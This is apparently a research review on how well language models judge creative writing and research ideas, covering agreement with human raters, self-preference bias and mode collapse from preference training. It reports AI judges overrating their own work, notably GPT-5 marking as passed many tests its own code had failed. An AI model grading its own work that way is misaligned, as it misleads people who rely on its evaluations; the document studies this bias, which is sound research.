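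| Quality | Human texts | AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Attractiveness, meaning a text's beauty and appeal to the reader, is probably the closest of the six to what a user wants when picking the best of ten drafts. The models were almost no help in judging it. They also judged overall creativity less well in machine-written texts than in human ones, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to choose among machine drafts.

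Modarres and colleagues put scored examples in the prompt, took a vote among three models, and let three models debate and revise their scores. None of these common remedies consistently beat the best single model. Rewording the questions, however, made a large difference. Claude's fluency scores after the rewording correlated at only 0.33 with its scores from before. Readers would presumably have understood both versions as the same question, so Claude's scores can't agree closely with theirs under both wordings.

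Counting the distinct words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", predicted the annotators' ratings of elaboration better than asking a model did. The count had a correlation of 0.67 with those ratings, and on the human-written texts it beat Claude by a statistically significant margin. This makes the models' own results on elaboration less impressive. Tutone and colleagues' judge did best on elaboration, and a larger vocabulary raised the models' creativity ratings in the five-sentence stories, but a judge that responded mainly to the amount of detail could produce all of these results without assessing whether the detail was good.

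Readers' opinions can also change after they finish a story. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, compared 115 readers' immediate and reflective judgments of machine-written stories. Reflection substantially changed both the ratings and how much the readers agreed. Researchers who collect ratings only once can't tell whether their model judge has matched readers' immediate or considered opinions. The considered opinion probably matters more to a magazine editor, while the immediate one might be all that matters for an app that serves quick bedtime stories.

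### How models rank ideas

Much of the evidence on newer models concerns ideas, especially research ideas. Experts can assess whether an idea is new and whether it would work, so a judge doesn't have to rely on taste alone. The results still vary widely.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, collected 1,103 ideas from 293 people on how to solve workplace problems and save water. Three trained raters and six models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the ideas. Individual models' scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.41 to 0.52. Averaging the six models' scores gave a correlation of 0.50, slightly below the best single model's.

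If the models made independent mistakes, averaging would cancel many of them out. But these figures imply that the models correlated with one another at about 0.8, assuming their scores were equally spread out. They agreed with each other far more than with people. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found a weaker version of the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.34 between models and 0.22 between models and reviewers. A panel of six models is therefore a poor substitute for six readers. The failure of voting and debate on the Persian texts is consistent with this.

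Lyu and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to context. People changed their ratings of 15 Kickstarter products when they learned details such as a product's market or its brand's prestige, while the models' ratings hardly changed. This lowers the agreement, but it may not be a fault in the models, because a famous brand doesn't make an idea more creative. Ten drafts written from one prompt also have no such context.

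The largest experiment gives one of the least favourable results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models propose hypotheses about an unsolved puzzle from each scientist's own paper, then asked the scientist to rate them. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings. None of the three models tested as judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web) correlated above 0.35 with the scientists on any quality. Scientists gave weak hypotheses low marks, but the models put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped. When the models compared two hypotheses, they chose the scientist's favourite 53% to 61% of the time.

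Some of this gap reflects the scientists' personal interests. They gave higher marks for feasibility and probability to hypotheses that resembled their own, and a judge given only the puzzle lacks that information. They also knew that a machine had written the hypotheses. But their ratings followed a pattern that the prompted judges missed. When Bao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on such ratings from biologists, it chose the more novel of two hypotheses 69% of the time. They calculated that independent reviewers of conference papers agree on the better of two papers 61% of the time, although that comparison involves different people and different material.

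Smaller experiments often conclude that a model agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts rated 50 machine-written research proposals, and their scores had a correlation of 0.56. The three best judges had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. This looks like a draw, but an average is easier to agree with than a single expert. If single experts correlate at $\rho$, another expert of the same quality should correlate with the average of $k$ experts at

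$$\rho\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

For two experts and a $\rho$ of 0.56, this is 0.63. So the judges did a little worse than a third expert would have, though with 50 proposals the difference could be chance.

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the judge with individual experts. The judge agreed with the experts on 68% of comparisons between machine-written research reports, while the experts agreed with each other on 58%. But the study used only 10 pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the judge's agreement rate is 54% to 80%. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with two annotators about originality in roughly 72% of 60 comparisons, but each comparison set a model's proposal against an idea from a real paper. A judge that preferred one kind of author could agree with the annotators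 without being able to tell good machine proposals from bad ones.

Experts may also reward detail, as lay readers of stories do. When experts in *Ideation Arena* (2026) compared proposals from systems of similar strength, they chose the longer one 53% to 59% of the time, depending on the criterion. Longer proposals may well be better thought out, but if models and experts both favor length itself, some of their agreement comes from that preference.

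### When researchers carried the ideas out

A judge that agrees with experts will also repeat their mistakes, and experts can be badly wrong about an idea on paper. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned research ideas. A language model agent had produced 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarises the experiment, the work took around 100 hours per idea, and 58 reviewers then assessed the results. The table shows how the average scores changed from the written idea to the finished project:

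| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before researchers tried the ideas, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective than the human ideas, scoring them 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures.

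A model's judgment had already shaped which AI ideas people saw. The agent wrote about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. An idea that beats so many others probably wins partly because of features that impress a reader without affecting the experiment's result. If the human reviewers liked the same features, they would overrate the winners too, and the scores would fall when someone ran the experiments, which would explain the pattern. The top-ranked ideas were less good than they looked, but we can't tell whether the model's ranking was better than a random choice, because Si and colleagues didn't have researchers carry out the ideas that lost the tournament.

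Readers' reactions to a finished story are the outcome itself, whereas experts' reactions to a research proposal are a forecast of how the research will turn out. A model's agreement with readers about fiction is therefore more meaningful than its agreement with reviewers about proposals.

### Judging one's own ideas

People are not very good at judging their own creative work, so a model that judges its own imperfectly may still do as well as they do. In *Role of Creativity in the Effectiveness of Cognitive Reappraisal*, participants came up with new ways of looking at things that upset them and rated how creative each one was. Over 748 responses, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with experts' ratings and were higher on average (5.41 against 4.68). If the correlation were the same within each person's responses, someone who chose the idea they rated highest out of ten would gain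 only about a quarter of a standard deviation in expert-rated creativity over a random choice.

In the *Creativity* experiment, people choosing among their own ideas did no worse than outsiders choosing among the same ideas, but both groups often missed the most creative one. Judging their own ideas may therefore not be why people chose badly. *Semantic Memory Structure and Self-Evaluation of Creativity* reports that more creative and more intelligent people tend to judge their own work more accurately. *Metacognitive Feelings as a Source of Information for the Creative Process* describes a study in which people who found it easier to think of marketing ideas were more likely to overrate them, and those who overrated their ideas were worse at choosing among them.

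*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with a current model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra generated 72 ideas for AI research, using six systems of prompts and literature searches. Three experts scored the ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them, and GPT-6 Astra also scored its own ideas. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.57 among the experts themselves. Weaker models agreed less with the experts, down to 0.43 for the small open model Qwen3.8-27B.

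This is much higher than the 0.16 for people judging their own responses, though the tasks and the experts were too different for a direct comparison. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that models can't appreciate what they produce, at least for this kind of work. But it doesn't quite show that the model is as good as an expert. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the three experts' average, then by the formula above, a fourth expert would reach about 0.67. With 72 ideas, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.59 is roughly 0.41 to 0.72, so the model could be as good as an expert or worse.

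The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra judges its own ideas worse than another equally capable model would, because the other four judges were all weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5, which scored ideas in the main part of the project, wasn't included in the comparison with experts.

Choosing among these ideas was probably also easier than choosing among ten drafts from one prompt, because the six systems differed in quality and presented their ideas in different formats, which Liu and colleagues didn't standardize. Format clearly affects the scores. When the researchers expanded one system's short ideas into full proposals without changing the core idea, the average score for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08, while contribution fell slightly. None of the six qualities measured whether an expert enjoyed reading the idea, and models did worst on a similar question about the Persian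 texts.

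## Whether models favour their own work or machine writing in general

If a model ranks its own story above the others, the ranking alone doesn't show whether the model favours its own work, favours machine writing in general, or has correctly picked the best story.

A model's bias towards its own work doesn't affect its choice among ten of its own drafts if the bias raises all their scores equally. The bias matters when the model compares those drafts with a story by another model or a human writer.

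### The two-way model

A simple experiment can separate the explanations, at least partly. Several models describe the same items, a person describes them too, and every model then chooses between each machine description and the human one. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons in which judge $j$ chooses the text by generator $i$ over the human text. The two-way model is

$$y_{ij}=\mu+a_i+b_j+\gamma\,[i=j]+e_{ij}$$

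Here $\mu$ is a baseline share, $a_i$ is the extra appeal of generator $i$'s text to every judge, $b_j$ is judge $j$'s extra preference for machine text from any source, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The term $[i=j]$ equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures a model's extra preference for its own text.

Suppose three models produce these results:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
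|---|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Text by B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Text by C | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Models A and C have the same premium, 0.06, although A seems to favour itself strongly and C seems to favour the others. A chooses its own text 81% of the time and the other two models' texts 60% of the time on average, while C chooses its own 51% of the time and the others' 60%. The rest of each gap arises because every judge chooses A's text more often than C's. When every model judges every model's text, the least-squares estimate of the premium $\gamma$ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the rest, here 0.66 − 0.60.

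The other terms are harder to interpret. A high $a_i$ may mean that a generator writes well, or that it writes in a way that models favour and people don't. A high $\mu$ is ambiguous in the same way. To distinguish good judgment from a shared bias, researchers also need people to choose between the same texts.

### Descriptions of products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues ran this experiment in *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*, 2025) with 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film plot summaries. The five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. They chose machine-written text far more often than people did. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

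Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts and fitted the two-way model. The last column shows how large a premium would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time:

| Material | Trials | Own-model premium | p | Detectable premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 5,419 | +0.013 | 0.24 | 0.045 |
| Paper abstracts | 4,779 | −0.010 | 0.74 | 0.046 |
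| Film summaries | 11,630 | +0.054 | 0.07 | 0.085 |
| All three | 21,828 | +0.019 | 0.14 | 0.034 |

The p-values come from a permutation test. If models don't favour their own text, it shouldn't matter which judge counts as the "self" for each generator. Żatuchin therefore recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five generators. In the pooled data, 17 of the 120 gave a premium at least as large as the real one. The generator's own model was the judge that favoured its text most in only four of the 15 combinations of generator and material, compared with three expected by chance.

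The 95% interval for the pooled estimate runs from −0.008 to 0.046, so the true premium may not be exactly zero. Even the top of that range is small compared with the taste the models share. On GPT-4's product descriptions, the models' choices differed from people's by 41 to 59 percentage points.

The order in which two texts are presented can make a model seem strongly critical of its own work. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often than the other judges chose them, but order decided 72% of its verdicts on these pairs, against 26% of the other judges'. Among pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, Llama chose its own text 2 percentage points more often than the others did.

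The results also varied from run to run. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in a third. Pooling the runs and treating every trial as independent would have hidden this variation and produced a highly significant premium.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that whether models share one taste bears on its business. The counts are public, so others can check the calculation. The study has two more serious limits: all five models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the texts are fiction. The film summaries come closest to fiction, and they had the largest and least precisely estimated premium. Its 95% interval runs from −0.013 to 0.121, so models could still substantially favour their own narrative writing.

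The experiment also provides little evidence about favouritism between related models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only pair from one company. They showed no sign of favouring each other. In other experiments that Żatuchin reviews, including *Who Judges Matters*, judges favoured related models by 3 to 12 points.

### Differences between models

An average premium near zero could hide some models that favour their own work and others that favour other models' work. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found this pattern among 20 models that answered 100 general prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with other models' answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points, seeing each pair in both orders.

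They measure bias as how often a judge picks its own answer in both orders, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the judge picks a designated answer in both orders when comparing two other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three scored close to zero. The scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged only 0.02, about the same as the pooled premium in the product, paper and film data, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

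However, the individual scores may not measure self-preference alone. Yang and colleagues' baseline counts each pair of other models' answers twice, designating each answer in turn, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. It corrects for judges that choose by position, but not for answers that most judges like. If LongCat writes in a format that models generally prefer, it could get a high score without favouring its own work in particular. The equal scores from GPT-5 and Gemini reduce this problem only if those two share the other judges' preferences. A score near zero can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it chose by position almost every time.

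A judge's uncertainty can also look like favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem may not be able to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so may pick its own wrong answer by accident. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* repeated four earlier experiments and used judges' votes for other models' inferior answers as a control. Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

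About 21% of the effect remained on open-ended general instructions, compared with about 1% on a set of maths problems. The share might be larger still for fiction, where nobody can look up the right answer. But the researchers used other models to decide which open-ended answers were worse, so some of the remaining effect could reflect differences in taste.

In a few cases, strong self-preference survives careful controls. The judges in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* decided whether outputs met individual yes-or-no criteria. On programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models' code had failed. A strong model's mistakes are harder to spot, which could explain part of this twentyfold difference. But when the researchers grouped outputs by how hard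 they were to judge, GPT-5 was still 7 to 15 times as likely to overlook its own failures as those of unrelated models in three of the four groups.

GPT-5 scored its own medical advice almost 5 points out of 100 too high, compared with a panel of judges and allowing for its usual strictness. Many of the criteria for this advice are subjective. The two Llama models were less likely to overrate their own medical answers than those of unrelated models.

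Both projects also tested remedies. Yang and colleagues asked judges to pick a winner on each of five qualities and went with the majority, which reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. In the programming test, a majority vote among five judges from different families cut GPT-5's ratio from 20 to about 4.

### Familiarity and recognition

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why a model might favour its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) argues that model judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. A model's own text is usually very predictable to that model, so self-preference would be one case of a general preference for predictable text. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better models were at recognising their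 own summaries, the more they favoured them. This suggests that models favour their own text because they recognise it.

If models prefer their own text because it is familiar, a judge should rate another model's text as highly as its own when the two are equally predictable. It should also tend to choose the most predictable of its own ten drafts, which would be bad for a user who wants something original. If the preference comes from recognition instead, it should disappear when the judge can't tell which text is its own, and it should leave the order of the ten drafts mostly unchanged, since the judge could recognise them all.

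The rubric experiment tested both accounts on nine open models, using a ratio that is 1 when a judge overrates its own output no more often than unrelated models' output. To test familiarity, the researchers looked only at the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. The ratio there was 1.48 for code, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Familiarity therefore can't explain all the self-preference on code, but little or none remained on the other two tasks.

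To test recognition, they asked each judge whether it had written each output. On code, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. The difference was smaller on medical advice (1.01 against 0.78) and within the margin of error on simple instructions. This supports recognition as the explanation, but the causation could run the other way. A judge might be more likely to claim code it considered correct, and would then overrate the code it claimed even if authorship had no influence on its verdicts.

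On code, the ratio also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs to 5.32 for the longest. The researchers think longer outputs are harder to evaluate. If so, a judge may be especially unreliable about its own longer work, including stories.

Other evidence makes recognition less convincing. Two of the papers that Żatuchin reviews found no consistent ability among ten models to recognise their own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* also repeated the summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were inferior. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than inferior summaries by other models.

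In fiction, there is only weak evidence that familiarity explains models' preferences. Perplexity barely predicted the scores that Tutone and colleagues' judge gave machine-written stories, and Nik Khah and Bahreini found no sign that training increased models' preference for predictable stories.

A third possibility is that a model repeats the mistake it made when it produced the work. If it misinterprets a programming problem, it may write the wrong code and then approve it because it misinterprets the problem again, without recognising the code or finding it familiar. This could also explain the results of an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2024), in which models answered questions using one retrieved passage and one machine-written passage. Żatuchin applied the two-way model to those results and found an own-model premium of 0.15. But a passage that a model wrote restates the answer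 the model would already give, so the premium may reflect agreement with the content instead of a preference for its own writing.

Image captions raise the same problem. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions. Even after adjustments for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's captions, all 12 scored their own captions relatively highly. A model that mistakes a wolf for a dog when it writes a caption will probably make the same mistake when it judges one. Such repeated errors should contribute less to the bias in fiction, which has fewer facts to get wrong, although a model could easily overlook the same plot hole twice.

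### Stories and story plans

Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*, report that models favour their own fiction. They had GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each write 1,071 stories of four to six sentences, using the same sets of three words people had used in an earlier experiment. Each model then rated the creativity of its own stories and the human ones from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 gave its own stories many 4s and no 1s or 2s, and rated the human stories considerably lower. Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar but smaller difference.

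We can't tell why from this design. Four people rated the human stories but not the machine ones, so we don't know whether readers would have agreed that the machine stories were better. On very similar stories, Ismayilzada and colleagues found that lay readers preferred the machine-written ones and experts preferred the human ones. The comparisons also don't include either model's ratings of the other's stories, so GPT-3.5 might have rated Sonnet's stories just as highly as its own. Tutone and colleagues' judge gave higher marks to machine stories even though it had written none of them.

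For the human-written stories, GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.40, while those of Sonnet 3.7, the newer model, correlated at only 0.16. Sonnet showed less apparent favouritism than GPT-3.5 but predicted less well which stories people found creative.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full two-way design, but used story plans instead of finished stories. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 of 200 one-sentence constraints on a story's events, style, characters and setting, and did this 30 times. Every model then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence, without being told which model had made them.

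The models hadn't written the constraints, so a judge couldn't recognise its own wording. But each model's preferences were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

The raw scores seemed to show strong biases both for and against models' own selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own 0.90 points below. But nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average bias towards a model's own selections was 0.18 points. Without two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, it was 0.003 points.

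Removing judges after seeing their scores is risky, so another analysis kept all ten and let the premium differ between them. The average premium was again not statistically significant, but the premiums had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.6 points across judges. As in the experiment with 20 judges, an average near zero doesn't mean that every judge is impartial.

Chae and colleagues regard the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues' theory is about how predictable a text's wording is, and in this experiment the wording came from a shared list. The experiment shows that models don't generally overrate their own choice of story elements, but it doesn't show whether they overrate their own prose.

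### Authorship labels

Chae and colleagues then added labels, some of them false. They paired one of each judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally in the blind test. The judge scored each selection again, once labelled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher when the selection was labelled as the judge's own, regardless of which model had made it. All ten judges gave higher scores under that label, and six of them scored work above the blind level when it was labelled as their own and below it when it was labelled as another model's.

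Labels had a smaller effect on full research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. These results fit recognition better than familiarity as an explanation, because a label doesn't change the text. However, they only show how a model scores work that a prompt attributes to it, not whether it can recognise its own work without a label.

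Labels that distinguish AI from human authors have a much larger effect. Haverals and Martin used 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage, and people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some judges saw no labels, some saw the correct ones and some saw the two labels swapped. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version:

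| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels raised the models' preference for the same GPT-4 passages by 34 points and people's by 14. The effect persisted when the labels described the machine as "an award-winning AI" and the person only as "a human". In a second experiment, 14 models judged passages written by all 14, and swapping the labels changed their preference by 26 points.

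One of the styles was a lipogram, here a passage without the letter "e", but GPT-4's version contained nine "e"s. Models chose it 29% of the time with the correct labels and 64% of the time with the swapped ones, and one model praised it for leaving the letter out. People were less likely to choose it when the label said a person had written it. They seem to have checked the text because the rule was so clear, while the models relied more on the label.

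A model can rate machine writing highly in a blind test and still mark down work labelled as AI-written, because the label makes it respond to a claim about the author as well as to the text. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learned this bias against AI authorship from human writing and human ratings. The bias needn't affect a blind judgment if nothing in the text leads the model to infer who wrote it.

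Models' preference for machine writing also seems to depend on the human writing it is compared with. Without labels, the 13 models showed no preference for GPT-4's passages over Queneau's, although models clearly preferred machine-written product descriptions. Queneau's passages were probably much stronger than an ordinary product description, and the models were asked which text matched a style, not which was better. Haverals and Martin have published all the responses, so someone could fit the two-way model to the unlabelled choices from the second experiment to estimate the extra preference models have for their own literary prose.

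Removing authors' names is an easy precaution when a separate judge reads the stories. It is harder when a user asks a model to judge drafts in the same conversation where it wrote them, because the conversation shows who wrote what. If the same model wrote all ten drafts, they carry the same implicit label, so their ranking probably changes little. If the user adds a friend's story, the labels differ. Models rated their own work higher than another model's, and human work higher than AI work, but neither experiment compared "your own" with "a human's". We therefore can't predict whether the labels would help or hurt the friend's story.

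## Whether human ratings reward the familiar

Every comparison with readers so far has treated their ratings as the standard, but readers may rate a story higher partly because it feels familiar. A judge that matched their ratings perfectly would also score familiar stories higher, and a generator trained to maximize that judge's scores would write increasingly predictable stories.

People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and text that is easy to process strikes them as truer and better, so we might expect human ratings to favor familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same tendency, which it calls typicality bias, affects the human choices that developers use to train language models. "Typicality" here means how predictable a text is, whereas Ritchie used the word for how clearly an output belongs to its intended kind.

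### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues model the reward that raters' choices imply as the sum of an answer's true value and a bonus for being predictable:

$$r(y)=V(y)+\alpha\ln p_0(y)+c$$

Here $y$ is an answer to a given prompt, $V(y)$ is its true value, $p_0(y)$ is the probability a base model assigns to it given the prompt, and $c$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. Raters ignore predictability if $\alpha$ is 0, and favour the more predictable of two equally good answers if $\alpha$ is positive.

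To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. Moving an answer's lead in predictability from one standard deviation below average to one above raised its chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

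The test is limited as evidence about creative work because HelpSteer's answers weren't stories or poems, and correctness isn't artistic value. Even for ordinary answers, helpfulness depends on more than correctness. A clear answer is probably both more helpful and more predictable than an equally correct but muddled one, so some of the measured $\alpha$ may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

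Zhang and colleagues also examined four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more predictable one about 54% to 62% of the time, but this comparison didn't control for quality. In one dataset, GPT-4 made the choices, and model judges may have their own bias toward low-perplexity text.

There is less evidence from fiction, and the results depend on who is rating. In Tutone and colleagues' study, readers slightly preferred predictable stories. Lay readers rated unusual five-sentence stories lower, but experts rated them higher. If that pattern is general, a reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices would learn to favor the familiar, while one trained on experts' choices would not.

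### From a small bias to repeated answers

A modest bias in the ratings can have a large effect on a model trained on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer looks for the model $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

The second term is the penalty for drifting from the earlier copy of the model, which Zhang and colleagues take to be the base model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has a known solution:

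$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now substitute the biased reward. The term $c$ multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor, so it cancels. The predictability bonus becomes $e^{\alpha\ln p_0(y)/\beta}$, which is just $p_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Collecting the powers gives

$$p^*(y)\;\propto\;p_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{V(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor is constant among equally good answers, so the trained model's probabilities for them are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. Without the bias, the power would be 1 and training would not change the relative odds of those answers.

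Suppose a base model has three equally good ideas for a story. For illustration, let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and $\beta$ be 0.25, so the power is 3.

| Idea | Base model | Cubed | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| Second | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Third | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

Two independent drafts from the base model would share an idea 38% of the time, rising to 64% after training. This narrowing towards a model's most probable answers is called mode collapse, because the mode of a distribution is its most probable value.

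The bias also means that unusual work has to be better to become as common as familiar work. Suppose the third idea were better than the first. Without the bias, it would become as common as the first after training if people judging on value alone preferred it 56% of the time. With the bias, they would have to prefer it 67% of the time.

### How much the bias explains

However, the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token. In a 200-token story the total is 200 times the average, so an $\alpha$ of 0.5 on the average is equivalent to 0.0025 on the total. With the same $\beta$, the power falls from 3 to 1.01.

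Even that small a power has some effect, because whole stories differ enormously in probability. The paired stories that Nik Khah and Bahreini used differed by an average of 0.3 to 0.45 in log-probability per token. With a difference of 0.3, training would multiply the more predictable story's odds against the other by $e^{0.5\times0.3/0.25}$, or about 1.8. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would raise the factor to about 20. A bias of the measured size could therefore narrow the model's output slightly or severely, depending on how strongly the developer penalises drift.

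A second difficulty with blaming mode collapse mainly on biased preference data is that, in one test, most of the narrowing happened before the models were trained on such data. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and do preference training afterward. Zhang and colleagues followed the Tulu 3 family of models through both stages on a poetry task. They scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between poems written from the same prompt. The base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the total loss therefore occurred before preference training, which then roughly halved the remaining diversity.

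Other experiments also show large losses before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. The version that learned from two other models' answers lost 62% of the base model's diversity in supervised fine-tuning and another 4% in preference training. A version trained on more varied examples lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and another 23% in preference training. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original diversity. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's two model families, nearly all of the drop in surprise, as measured by an unrelated model, came in supervised fine-tuning, and preference training slightly reversed it.

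In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of diversity to the example answers used in fine-tuning, which cover a much narrower range of subjects and plots than the text a base model learns from. In their experiments, fine-tuning on more examples made the outputs less diverse. Larger models, which can imitate the examples more closely, lost more diversity than smaller ones.

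But fine-tuning doesn't have to make a model's output less varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did. After training on enough human answers, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers, and fine-tuning made them less so.

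These results fit Springer and colleagues' explanation. In both cases the model moves towards the diversity of its examples, which is low if a couple of other models wrote them and higher if thousands of people did. Skobelev and colleagues tested surveys and code, not fiction, and their result is about imitation. It doesn't rule out a further loss of diversity when a model trains on biased preferences, since with more data the model would only learn the bias more accurately.

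In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how the repetition arises as a model writes. In one example, GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city. They find that at each step, a model gives most of the probability to a few good continuations and ranks the other good ones far down the list, mixed in with bad ones. Raising the randomness therefore brings in nonsense along with fresh ideas. They don't identify which stage of training caused this pattern, so their finding is compatible with typicality bias.

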